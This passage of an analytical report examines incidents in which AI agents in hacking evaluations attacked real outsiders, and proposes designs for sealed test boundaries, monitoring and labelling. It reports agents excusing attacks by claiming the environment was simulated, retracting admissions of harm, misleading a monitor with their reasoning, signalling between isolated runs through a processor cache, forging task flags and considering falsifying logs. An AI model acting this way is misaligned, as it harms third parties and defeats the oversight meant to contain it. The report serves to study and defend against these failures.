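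They also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses one would have such a file too. Another was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme. All 15 arguments favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

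These experiments are limited because they start in the middle of a run, so a model may partly be continuing a pattern from its own history. Anthropic found evidence of this when it inserted a reminder to Mythos 5 about which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. In the multi-step runs, another AI model also invented the tool outputs, which may not match what a real network would have returned.

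### Did Mythos 5 believe what it wrote?

Anthropic tried two further methods, and neither gives a firm answer. One was to interrupt a copy of the run with a question. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% well before it published anything, and to almost zero by the time it did. The model may have talked itself into a false belief, or it may have become less willing to admit doubt.

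The wording of the question mattered too. Describing it as a private note that the operators would not read raised the acknowledgement rate from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Anthropic points out that such contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

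The other method studied activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. One tool translates patterns of activations into short English descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning before 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. A different tool detected signals associated with words such as "probably" slightly more often when the model wrote about a simulation (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

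These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The first tool can invent things. It also sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which may reflect hidden motives or may just summarise a passage in which the model was arguing for continuing. Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But relying on written reasoning misled Anthropic in July. The edited re-runs are probably more useful for judging conduct, because they show what the model did when the evidence changed and don't require it to report its beliefs accurately. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

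### What simulated re-creations can add

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built simulated hacking tasks in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

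Anthropic also gave the models ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, yet it describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try.

The rates probably overstate what would happen in real work. An AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every severely harmful hacking run, the model had also written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. So Anthropic can't rule out that the same model would hold back when facing a convincingly real system.

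A model may behave worse if it suspects its targets are fake, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, but better if it suspects someone is testing its conduct. The second suspicion may explain some of the improvement in newer models. In the AISI team's simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment. The problem persists in later releases. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and complains that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

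Such results can be hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. But in 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

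Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real people, and OpenAI has reported this kind of awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. The simulation percentages are poor forecasts, but they show what a model is willing to do when it decides, possibly wrongly, that nothing is real. They can't show whether containment failed in the original incident, because a simulated sandbox has no real boundary.

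### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

A model's false belief can also mislead the system that monitors it. Anthropic ran the incident transcripts through one of its offline monitors, in which an AI model reviews an agent's activity after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

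Always removing the reasoning would not be a good fix. The same monitor would have flagged the research model's attack, but probably only because the model recognised the harm and wrote about it. The reasoning hid the other attack, so a monitor needs to treat an admission of harm as a warning but not clear an action because the model calls it harmless. Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors, built to stop agents that probe a sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet, reliably catch these behaviours. Operators can also check whether an agent has reached the internet, regardless of what it believes.

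### "It thought it was a game, so nothing failed"

This argument draws a conclusion about the environment from a claim about the model, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if the claim is true. Suppose an actor fires a real gun that everyone on the set believed was a prop. The actor may be blameless, but the people responsible for checking the gun have still failed. Similarly, Irregular's network should have been closed regardless of the models' reasoning. AISI (2026) says of its own tests that the environment must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

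The argument has some merit as a defence of the models, because Anthropic's prompt had misled them and an honest, reasonable mistake should reduce blame. But an actor who noticed that the gun looked real and chose not to check it would be less innocent. The defence is therefore weak for Mythos 5, which had such warnings but barely changed its behaviour. It is somewhat stronger for the research model, which at least investigated. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew that the company was real and was mistaken about permission.

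Being in a simulation also doesn't make every action acceptable. In the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, which cheema quotes, Anthropic says it is prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Mythos 5 may have learned something different in training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation in those episodes, and Anthropic suspects that so much simulated training biases its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

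Some of the blame therefore belongs to the developer. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### "It crossed the boundary, so it meant to"

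The opposite argument infers the agent's motive from the result, but an agent can go beyond its intended limits without noticing that a boundary is missing. Several of these models also showed signs of wanting to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own practice target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. In a re-run, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. An agent determined to reach the internet would not have given up so readily.

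Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, working with other agents or trying to hide what it had done. The lack of intent to escape doesn't excuse the models' recklessness, but it changes the remedy. A way to quit might have prevented the research model's attack, but Mythos 5 also needed different training.

A model's reasoning is stronger evidence of bad conduct when it gives a reason against what the model then does. A statement such as "This is simulated" deserves less weight because it would excuse the attack that follows. An innocent mistake is much less likely for the OpenAI agents that wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and then attacked it. Even those agents broke out only as a means to an end. To show that an agent intended to defeat containment, investigators would need evidence that it recognised a barrier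 as one meant to hold and then chose to get past it. The incidents at Irregular could hardly have produced such evidence, because the barrier was missing.

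## How can a test keep its planted weaknesses apart from its real boundaries?

Testers can put everything an agent may attack inside an outer layer that no task requires it to cross. If the agent gets past that layer, containment has failed, and testers can tell without studying the agent's reasoning.

### Share nothing across the outer layer

In the invented network described earlier, the software server is the weak point because the agent has to use it and it is also part of the boundary. An agent skilled enough to attack the practice server can use the same skills to attack the software server. In a safer design, the testers load the agent's software server with programs before the run and then disconnect it from the internet. The agent can then take over that server completely and still be inside the firewall.

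OpenAI's package server was part of the boundary, and repairing it in July didn't contain the agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the server from that environment. OpenAI's plan of action now requires two layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It also calls for controls that stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

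Credentials need the same separation. A password planted on a practice server should not work anywhere else. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the model's API keys, which let software send requests to the model, outside the test environment. An agent that takes over its whole machine then finds no keys there.

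Runs should also be separate from each other. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If testers gave every run its own package server and deleted it afterwards, agents could not use the server to leave notes for agents in other runs.

Complete separation is difficult because even well-isolated runs may share a processor. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. In one case, an agent sent a signal by changing the state of data in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and another agent read it by timing how quickly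 it could fetch data. When OpenAI began monitoring this channel, the agents switched to shared storage. Putting each high-risk run on its own physical machine would close the cache channel but would be expensive for a test with thousands of runs.

### Block outside traffic by default

Anthropic's practices, issued on 31 August, allow no outside connection by default except the one to the model's API. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI has gone further and ended internet access for frontier models during training.

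Blocking web pages is not enough to seal a test. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the configuration of DNS, the directory that turns website names into network addresses. A sealed test therefore needs its own directory that never forwards lookups to the public one. For high-risk work, OpenAI's plan also prohibits "transitive" access, which means reaching the internet through another system that is connected to it.

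For tests that need some outside access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway that all traffic must pass through. The gateway is part of the outer layer, so it should not be a target in the exercise or run the same software as a target.

### Use names that cannot belong to a stranger

In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, reserved the domain ending .test for testing. Nobody can register a name with that ending, so a lookup that leaks onto the public internet should find nothing. If Irregular's fictional company had used such a name, the agents that looked it up could not have landed on a real company's website.

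Testers should take similar care with network addresses. The public internet doesn't carry traffic to private ranges, which include all addresses that begin with 10. But the operator's own offices and servers may use the same ranges, so testers should choose addresses that nothing else on their network uses.

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run. A reserved domain name makes that check unnecessary for the domain, but it doesn't stop an agent from searching for the fictional company by name. In one case, a model at Irregular ended up on a site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

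PyPI has no equivalent of the .test domain, which is reserved for testing. Mythos 5 could publish its malicious package because the fictional company's documents mentioned an unregistered package name. Testers can avoid this by first registering a harmless placeholder under any such name, or by leaving unregistered names out of their documents.

The agent can also tell from a .test address that it is in a test. This matters little when testing whether the agent can exploit a flaw, but it could distort a test of how it behaves. Testers who need realistic names can buy an ordinary-looking domain and keep renewing it. Any leaked traffic will then reach their own server, which can raise an alarm.

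### Put a marker behind each planted weakness

Testers can learn which route an agent took to the flag by placing a different random string behind each planted weakness, at a point the agent would normally reach only by using that weakness.

Suppose the practice server has two planted weaknesses, a weak password and an old file-sharing program, and both lead to the flag. The testers put one marker in the account that the password opens and another in a folder that only the file-sharing flaw exposes. They put a third on the machine that hosts the test, outside the outer layer, where no planted weakness leads.

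| What the logs contain | Likely explanation | What the testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The flag and the password marker | The agent guessed the password | Count the success |
| The flag and the file-sharing marker | The agent exploited the old program | Count the success |
| The flag alone | The agent took an unplanned route inside the test | Read the transcript and perhaps discard the score |
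| The host marker | The agent got past the outer layer | Stop the batch and treat it as a containment failure |
| A marker from another run | Agents exchanged information, or one run could read another's files | Stop the batch and look for the shared channel |

The last row works only if every run has its own markers. The markers must also be truly random, because OpenAI's agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without solving it. Even then, markers don't prove which route an agent took. An agent can reach the flag by an unplanned route and come across the password marker later, so investigators still need the order of events from the logs.

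OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment. They serve much the same purpose as the host marker, since an agent doing honest work has no reason to touch them.

Some of the newest tests have no planted weaknesses to mark. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real systems, such as mobile devices and databases, with their normal defences and no added flaws. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a practice network with no planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, using attack paths that AISI hadn't planted.

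When a test counts unexpected routes as valid results, testers can't separate planned from unplanned attacks by the flaw the agent used, but they can still separate them by location. Every system inside the outer layer is a target, but the layer itself is not. The outer layer therefore matters more than it does in a test with a short list of known flaws.

### Check the task and the wall before every batch

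Agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other routes, so Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route works. The most reliable check is a script that performs the intended solution in the same environment the agent will get. Such a script would have caught the container that failed to start in o1-preview's 2024 test.

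The script would not have caught AISI's mistake, because the route existed and only the prompt ruled it out. Someone also needs to check each step of the solution against the instructions. The designers of tests such as Zero Energy may have no solution to run, but they can at least give the agent a way to report that it is stuck and end the task.

To check the real boundary, the operator should first run a script inside the test that tries to load a web page, look up a public domain name, send an email and reach the operator's other systems. Every attempt should fail. Such a script would find a simple fault like the one Irregular reported. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that isolation controls were not configured for the affected tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

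One successful check of the real boundaries is not enough. OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear by accident when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although no model had compromised an outside system. Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

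To find unknown flaws, which ordinary requests won't reveal, Anthropic asks testers to have the model attack the sandbox before the evaluation. The model studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

During this check, the agent is allowed to break out of the first sandbox, and the second sandbox is the boundary meant to hold. Testers need to record this change, or the logs of a successful check will look like those of a containment failure. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend attacking the controls before use, but they would use AI for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible because a model that can find a flaw in the controls may also be able to exploit it.

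### Why a short clean trial proves little

Testers would need a very large number of runs without incidents to justify skipping some of this work. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and a smaller trial could easily miss an event that rare.

Suppose that runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an incident. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, testers need this probability to fall to 5%, which happens when *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs.

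| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of a record this clean if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 33 | 99% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 330 | 90% |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

If a single incident occurs during testing, the number of runs needed rises to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that testers notice every incident. If they miss half, they need twice as many runs.

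The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that runs are independent. If a technician leaves a firewall off, it is off for every run in the batch. Suppose 30,000 runs consist of 300 batches of 100, and each batch has its own settings. For an error that affects a whole batch, the testers have only 300 independent observations, so they can rule out only an error rate above 1 batch in 100. Even that assumes an open firewall always leads to a visible incident, and at Irregular it rarely did. Agents can also make runs dependent by leaving messages for one another. The calculation also doesn't apply to a new model, which may behave differently from the model that produced the clean record.

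Counting clean runs is also an inefficient way to find an open connection. If incidents occur in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs would usually show none, yet one web request from an affected machine would have exposed the fault immediately. Run counts are better suited to measuring how often agents stray. They can't certify a boundary, which requires direct checks for bad settings and deliberate attacks to find unknown flaws.

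### Watch runs and stop those that leave scope

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. If a run goes outside its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic's own monitor blocks suspicious commands before they run.

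Ordinary alarms are of little use in a hacking test, as OpenAI's scanning alert showed. Irregular reports the same problem with most monitoring tools. Its incidents also tended to happen late, often hundreds of steps into a run.

A sealed outer layer makes the problem much easier. The monitor only has to detect traffic leaving the test, and doesn't need to determine whether an attack on a practice server is legitimate. In a properly sealed test, no traffic should leave except through the connection to the model. Once testers permit other outside traffic, the monitor has to assess its purpose as well as its destination, which brings back false alarms.

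A monitor also has to distinguish the boundaries an agent may attack from those that are off limits. SandboxEscapeBench plants weaknesses in the container itself, so a monitor that ended every run in which an agent probed its container would make the test useless. The monitor should allow attacks on the container and watch the virtual machine around it.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, though the company made the estimate after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the 27 June alert showed, so OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody responds soon. The Australian guidance recommends testing the emergency shutdown as well, which would show how long it takes to stop a run.

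Monitoring can't replace a real boundary. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief about agents in ordinary use, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, which the agent can't get around by argument. This advice also applies to tests, particularly since Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

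### What the operators have adopted

The table compares these rules with Anthropic's practices, AISI's August incident report and OpenAI's plan of action.

| Design rule | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outer layer | A hardened sandbox, ideally with a second one around it during the escape test | Limits set in advance on what a misbehaving agent can do | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network isolation |
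| Outside traffic | None by default, except to the model's API | Only with a specific justification | None for high-risk work, except to a service with saved web pages |
| Reserved names | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Markers | No rule | No rule | Tripwires, but not for planted weaknesses |
| Solvable tasks | Confirmed before a run | Extra checks on the intended route | No rule |
| Checks of the outer layer | Before every evaluation, plus a supervised escape attempt | No rule | Regular automated attacks |
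| Live monitoring | Ends runs that leave scope | Flags or blocks out-of-scope actions | Alerts staff, who can end runs |

Anthropic's practices are the closest to a checklist an outside tester could follow. OpenAI's plan is stronger on what happens after one layer fails, as one would expect given how its agents got out. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made its three promised changes, to internet access, live monitoring and test design, and could resume most evaluations.

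Irregular has promised an open whitepaper on best practice, but it apparently hadn't published one by early December 2026.

The lack of a rule on names is easy to fix. A bigger gap may be that Anthropic's practices apply to cyber evaluations, while other tests can cause the same trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents from Trajectory Labs probed the research group's real website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which measures how a model behaves rather than how well it hacks. Any test that gives a capable agent tools and a difficult goal needs an outer layer.

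### Does a sealed test understate the danger?

Real attackers look things up, download tools and communicate with their victims. A test that prevents an agent from doing these things may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal, and a developer who trusts the score may release the model with too few safeguards. AISI had opened its network for this reason, and Irregular argues that without controlled internet access, "threat scenarios lose fidelity". CyberScoop reported Irregular's defence, but also quoted security specialists who criticised the companies for failing to design their sandboxes securely.

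The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. An agent that has to turn a known flaw into an attack mainly needs the program and enough time, while one that has to plan a whole campaign, starting with research on the victim, loses more without the internet. Neither Irregular's account nor AISI's incident report gives a figure for how much lower scores would be without access. Testers could find out by running the same tasks with and without it. Until they do, it is hard to know how much accuracy they gain from access and how much safety they give up for it.

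Much of the realism can also come from the targets, without an open connection to third parties. Zero Energy has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks, and *FrontierCyber* uses real devices and software.

Testers can give a sealed agent recorded copies of websites to restore some of what it loses. OpenAI copied and indexed a large amount of web content because models need to practise finding information, and training without it would be too unlike their later work. Copies also let testers search for published solutions and remove them. But a copied site can't send a confirmation email, approve an account or answer a question. If the service that supplies the copies keeps a live connection, it can also become a way out, as the package server did. OpenAI's plan permits live fetching for some lower-risk work, case by case.

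Filtered access keeps sites live but limits which ones the agent can reach. It suits a test that needs a few specific services, but it works badly with a site such as GitHub, as the Kimi K3 case showed. A filter that lets agents read pages but not post or log in would have prevented most of what Mythos 5 did to the open-source maintainer, although on some sites even a read request can trigger an action.

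Live monitoring allows the most realism but the least protection. Anthropic will consider internet access for tests of its unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. This is hard to do because an agent can cause harm with a single request, before a person has read the alert.

The need for realism therefore justifies exceptions, but not open access by default. Some things real attackers do, such as deceiving a volunteer who maintains free software, are off limits to testers no matter how informative they would be. Testers can play the volunteer themselves or have another model do it, though the agent may notice the substitution.

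A reasonable compromise is to keep most runs sealed and give a small, closely watched sample filtered internet access. If 1 online run in 10,000 causes an incident, a test with 5,000 online runs has a 39% chance of at least one, while a test with 100 has a 1% chance. But in AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, and at that rate 100 online runs would produce about eight. A small sample is therefore safe only if the filter works or someone can stop a run before it does damage.

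## How should boundaries be labelled before a test, and who should see the labels?

Before a test begins, the operators should write down every boundary in it, state whether they are relying on each one, and have the responsible people sign the list. Everyone who runs or defends the test should see the whole list. The agent should see only the rules it has to follow. The public should see the list later, with evidence that nobody has changed it.

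### A boundary list for the invented network

This list is for the safer version of the invented network, in which the testers load programs onto the software server in advance and disconnect it from the internet.

| | Weak password on the practice server | Software server | Outer firewall | Separation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gives the agent a flaw to exploit | Supplies programs | Keeps the agent's traffic inside the test | Stops agents in different runs from communicating |
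| Label | Planted | Not relied on | Meant to hold | Meant to hold |
| Expected state | The password works and leads to the flag | Has the programs, but no route to the internet | Blocks all outside traffic | Each run has its own servers |
| Check before the batch | A script logs in and reads the flag | A script requests an outside page through it and gets nothing | A script tries web, email and name lookups, and all fail | A script in one run fails to find a file left in another |
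| Wording in the agent's prompt | "Retrieve the flag from the practice server" | "You may install programs from this server, but do not attack it" | "Do not access anything outside this network" | "Do not communicate with other agents" |
| Person responsible | Test designer | Test designer | Network engineer | Network engineer |
| Event that stops the run | None, since this is the task | None, but staff review the run if the agent takes over the server | Any outside connection | A marker from another run appears |

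The list needs a third label, "not relied on", because operators don't depend on every boundary they leave intact to contain the agent. The testers planted no flaw in the software server, and the agent has no permission to take it over, but an agent that took it over would still be behind the firewall. OpenAI made a similar point about the isolation that o1-preview got around in 2024, but only afterwards. If OpenAI had labelled that isolation "not relied on" in a dated list before the test, readers could check the claim.

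The row of checks is probably the most useful part. If nobody can say how they checked a boundary that is meant to hold, the test isn't ready to start. OpenAI wanted to keep its agents apart, and anyone who had tried to fill in the check for that boundary would probably have found that the agents could read each other's files on the package server.

### Is this alarm ours?

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems or buildings. Because this work looks like a crime, the testers agree beforehand on rules of engagement, a document that sets out who may attack what and by which methods. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, recommends listing the network addresses of permitted targets, the systems that are off limits and the people to call. The plan should also define what counts as an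 incident and state who can restart the test after one. Testers may depart from the plan only with permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed it.

The rules of engagement also help with deconfliction, in which defenders find out whether an alarm comes from an exercise or a real attack. Testers can disclose which addresses they will attack from, and they keep a log of each command with its time and target. If the defenders don't know about the test, a trusted third party can check whether the activity is part of the test before the defenders respond.

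The European Central Bank (ECB) has a more elaborate scheme for banks and other financial firms. Its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes simulated attacks on a firm's live systems, which a small control team inside the firm knows about but the firm's defenders don't. According to the *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team normally lets the defenders respond as they would to a real attack. If the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or have called the police, the team's leader pauses the test and deals with the problem while revealing as little as possible. A firm that tips off its defenders may not receive its certificate for the test.

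A TIBER-EU test is kept secret from the defenders because it tests them. An agent test examines the agent, so the operator's security staff should normally have the whole boundary list. An exception would be a drill to see how quickly the staff can shut down a run.

NIST allows administrators to set their monitoring tools to ignore activity from penetration testers' addresses. That may be reasonable for professionals who have signed the rules, but it would be dangerous with an agent because it would silence the alarms for the machine that needs watching. The monitoring should ignore attacks from that machine only when they are aimed at a permitted target.

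The other habit is to relax once an alarm turns out to come from an exercise, as OpenAI's responders apparently did on 27 June. If a boundary list had labelled the package server "meant to hold" and made any attack on it a reason to stop, the responders could have acted without first working out what the agents were doing.

After a test, defenders following the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) match their log entries to each step of the attack on a single timeline and report anything the testers left behind. Operators of agent tests could similarly compare network logs with transcripts and report anything left behind, such as a stray note on a server. They should store the logs where the agent can't edit them, since some of OpenAI's agents considered falsifying records of their own actions.

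### Who can sign for a boundary?

In September 2019, a sheriff in Iowa arrested two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, for burglary while they were carrying a letter of authorisation. The state's court administration had hired their employer, Coalfire, to test the security of its buildings and computers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed the men to impersonate staff and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms.

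Late at night, the men found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. They closed it, let it lock and then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. The deputies phoned some of the officials named in the letter and seemed satisfied. The sheriff, who arrived later, thought that using a tool on the door broke the rule against forcing doors. One of the contacts in the letter hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The men spent nearly 24 hours in custody.

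The wording was only part of the problem. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that the sheriff insisted he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such a test. Coalfire's chief executive said the company hadn't understood that ownership was split between the state and the county. The client had asked Coalfire not to warn the local police, and state officials hadn't warned them either.

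The client and the testers also disagreed about what the client had ordered. In September, the Associated Press (2019) quoted the court administration as saying that it had not hired Coalfire for "forced entry into a building". In October, the Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside investigation had found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor, but had found no deception or ill intent on either side. It was also unclear whether the state courts had authority over security outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

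That same month, Iowa's Supreme Court banned break-ins and after-hours entry in courthouse security tests. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020, and the testers received a $600,000 settlement six years later. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) argues that restrictions like the court's leave weaknesses undiscovered. It also says that a state trooper met the testers in another building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on, although the Associated Press had reported that nobody detected them there.

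For agent tests, the case suggests that the person who signs for a boundary must control it, and that responders need a contact who will answer at night. It also shows why it helps to try out the wording on someone who wasn't in the planning meetings. "Force open" evidently meant one thing to the testers and another to the sheriff, and "internet access" could easily cause the same confusion.

The operators don't have the authority to put some systems in scope. NIST advises that if part of the target is on someone else's network, the owner usually has to consent in writing. AISI could not have authorised an attack on the GitHub maintainer, however it worded the prompt.

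When one company supplies the model and another runs the test, both should sign the same list of boundaries. Doing so might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access. The company running the network would fill in the firewall's expected state and the result of the check, and the developer would read both before approving the prompt. TIBER-EU sets a precedent by letting a supplier's staff join the control team while the firm under test remains accountable.

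### Give the agent rules, not descriptions

Anthropic now asks testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. It wants them to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").

A claim about the agent's network access may be false if the testers are mistaken about their own network. The agent may then decide that whatever contradicts the claim is fake, and Anthropic suspects that this happened with Claude. An instruction not to use the internet makes sense whether the firewall is on or off, so a technician's mistake doesn't make it misleading. It also makes the transcript easier to judge, because an agent that loads an outside page has clearly broken a rule.

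Forbidding internet access hints that there is some, and an agent that believes it is offline may not look for a connection. But that belief prevents access only until the agent tries to connect. A better prompt would allow for access being left open by mistake: "Do not access the internet. If you find that you can reach it, stop and report this."

The instruction also has to be precise enough to follow. If an agent is told to stay off the internet, it may be unclear whether installing a program from the software server counts. Addresses are clearer than general terms, so the prompt could permit connections only to two listed machines. Testers should copy this wording from the boundary list into both the prompt and the monitor's instructions. Otherwise, the prompt may forbid something the task requires, as AISI's did when it put the real entry point out of scope.

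### When a label gives the test away

The agent should not see which weaknesses are planted. In a test of ability, this information would give away part of the answer, as the hints in SandboxEscapeBench did.

In a test of conduct, the label would tell the agent that someone is watching how it behaves. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. NIST notes that administrators sometimes tighten their security settings before an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards, which is one reason many organisations also run unannounced tests.

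Models can often recognise a test without any label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. In every model, the probe at the best-performing layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranks them correctly 70% of the time.

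That is far from perfect, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Small cues can also change behaviour. Ghosh found that a single sentence about recording sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating.

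Telling the agent more about its boundaries makes a test safer but can make the results less accurate. Testers can reduce this conflict by giving the agent a rule without explaining why it is there. For example, if they leave a password in a settings file to see whether the agent will use it, they can include "Use only the credentials we gave you" among the ordinary rules of the task. The rule covers the planted password and every real one, and only the boundary list records which one is planted.

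If the prompt includes the rule about passwords, the test measures whether the agent obeys a stated rule, but testers may want to know what it does when nobody has mentioned passwords. In that case, they can leave out the rule, as long as the planted password leads only to systems inside the outer layer. They should still include the rules about the firewall and other real boundaries, even though an observant agent might notice that the prompt covers some things and not others.

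Withholding a label is also different from lying about it. Testers who don't mention a planted password have told the agent nothing false, so nothing it finds will contradict what they said. If they assure it that a simulated company is real, they may teach later models to distrust such assurances, even true ones.

Developers can also work on the model itself. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes measuring awareness that the model didn't put into words and inhibiting the internal patterns that represent it. Outside testers usually lack the access to do this, so they depend more on careful wording.

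### Fixing the list before the public sees it

An operator can't publish the full list of labels before the test, because it contains the test's solution and might help an attacker. But if the list appears only after an incident, outsiders may suspect that the operator has changed a boundary's label from "meant to hold" to "not relied on". The operator needs a way to commit to the list's wording before the test and reveal it afterwards.

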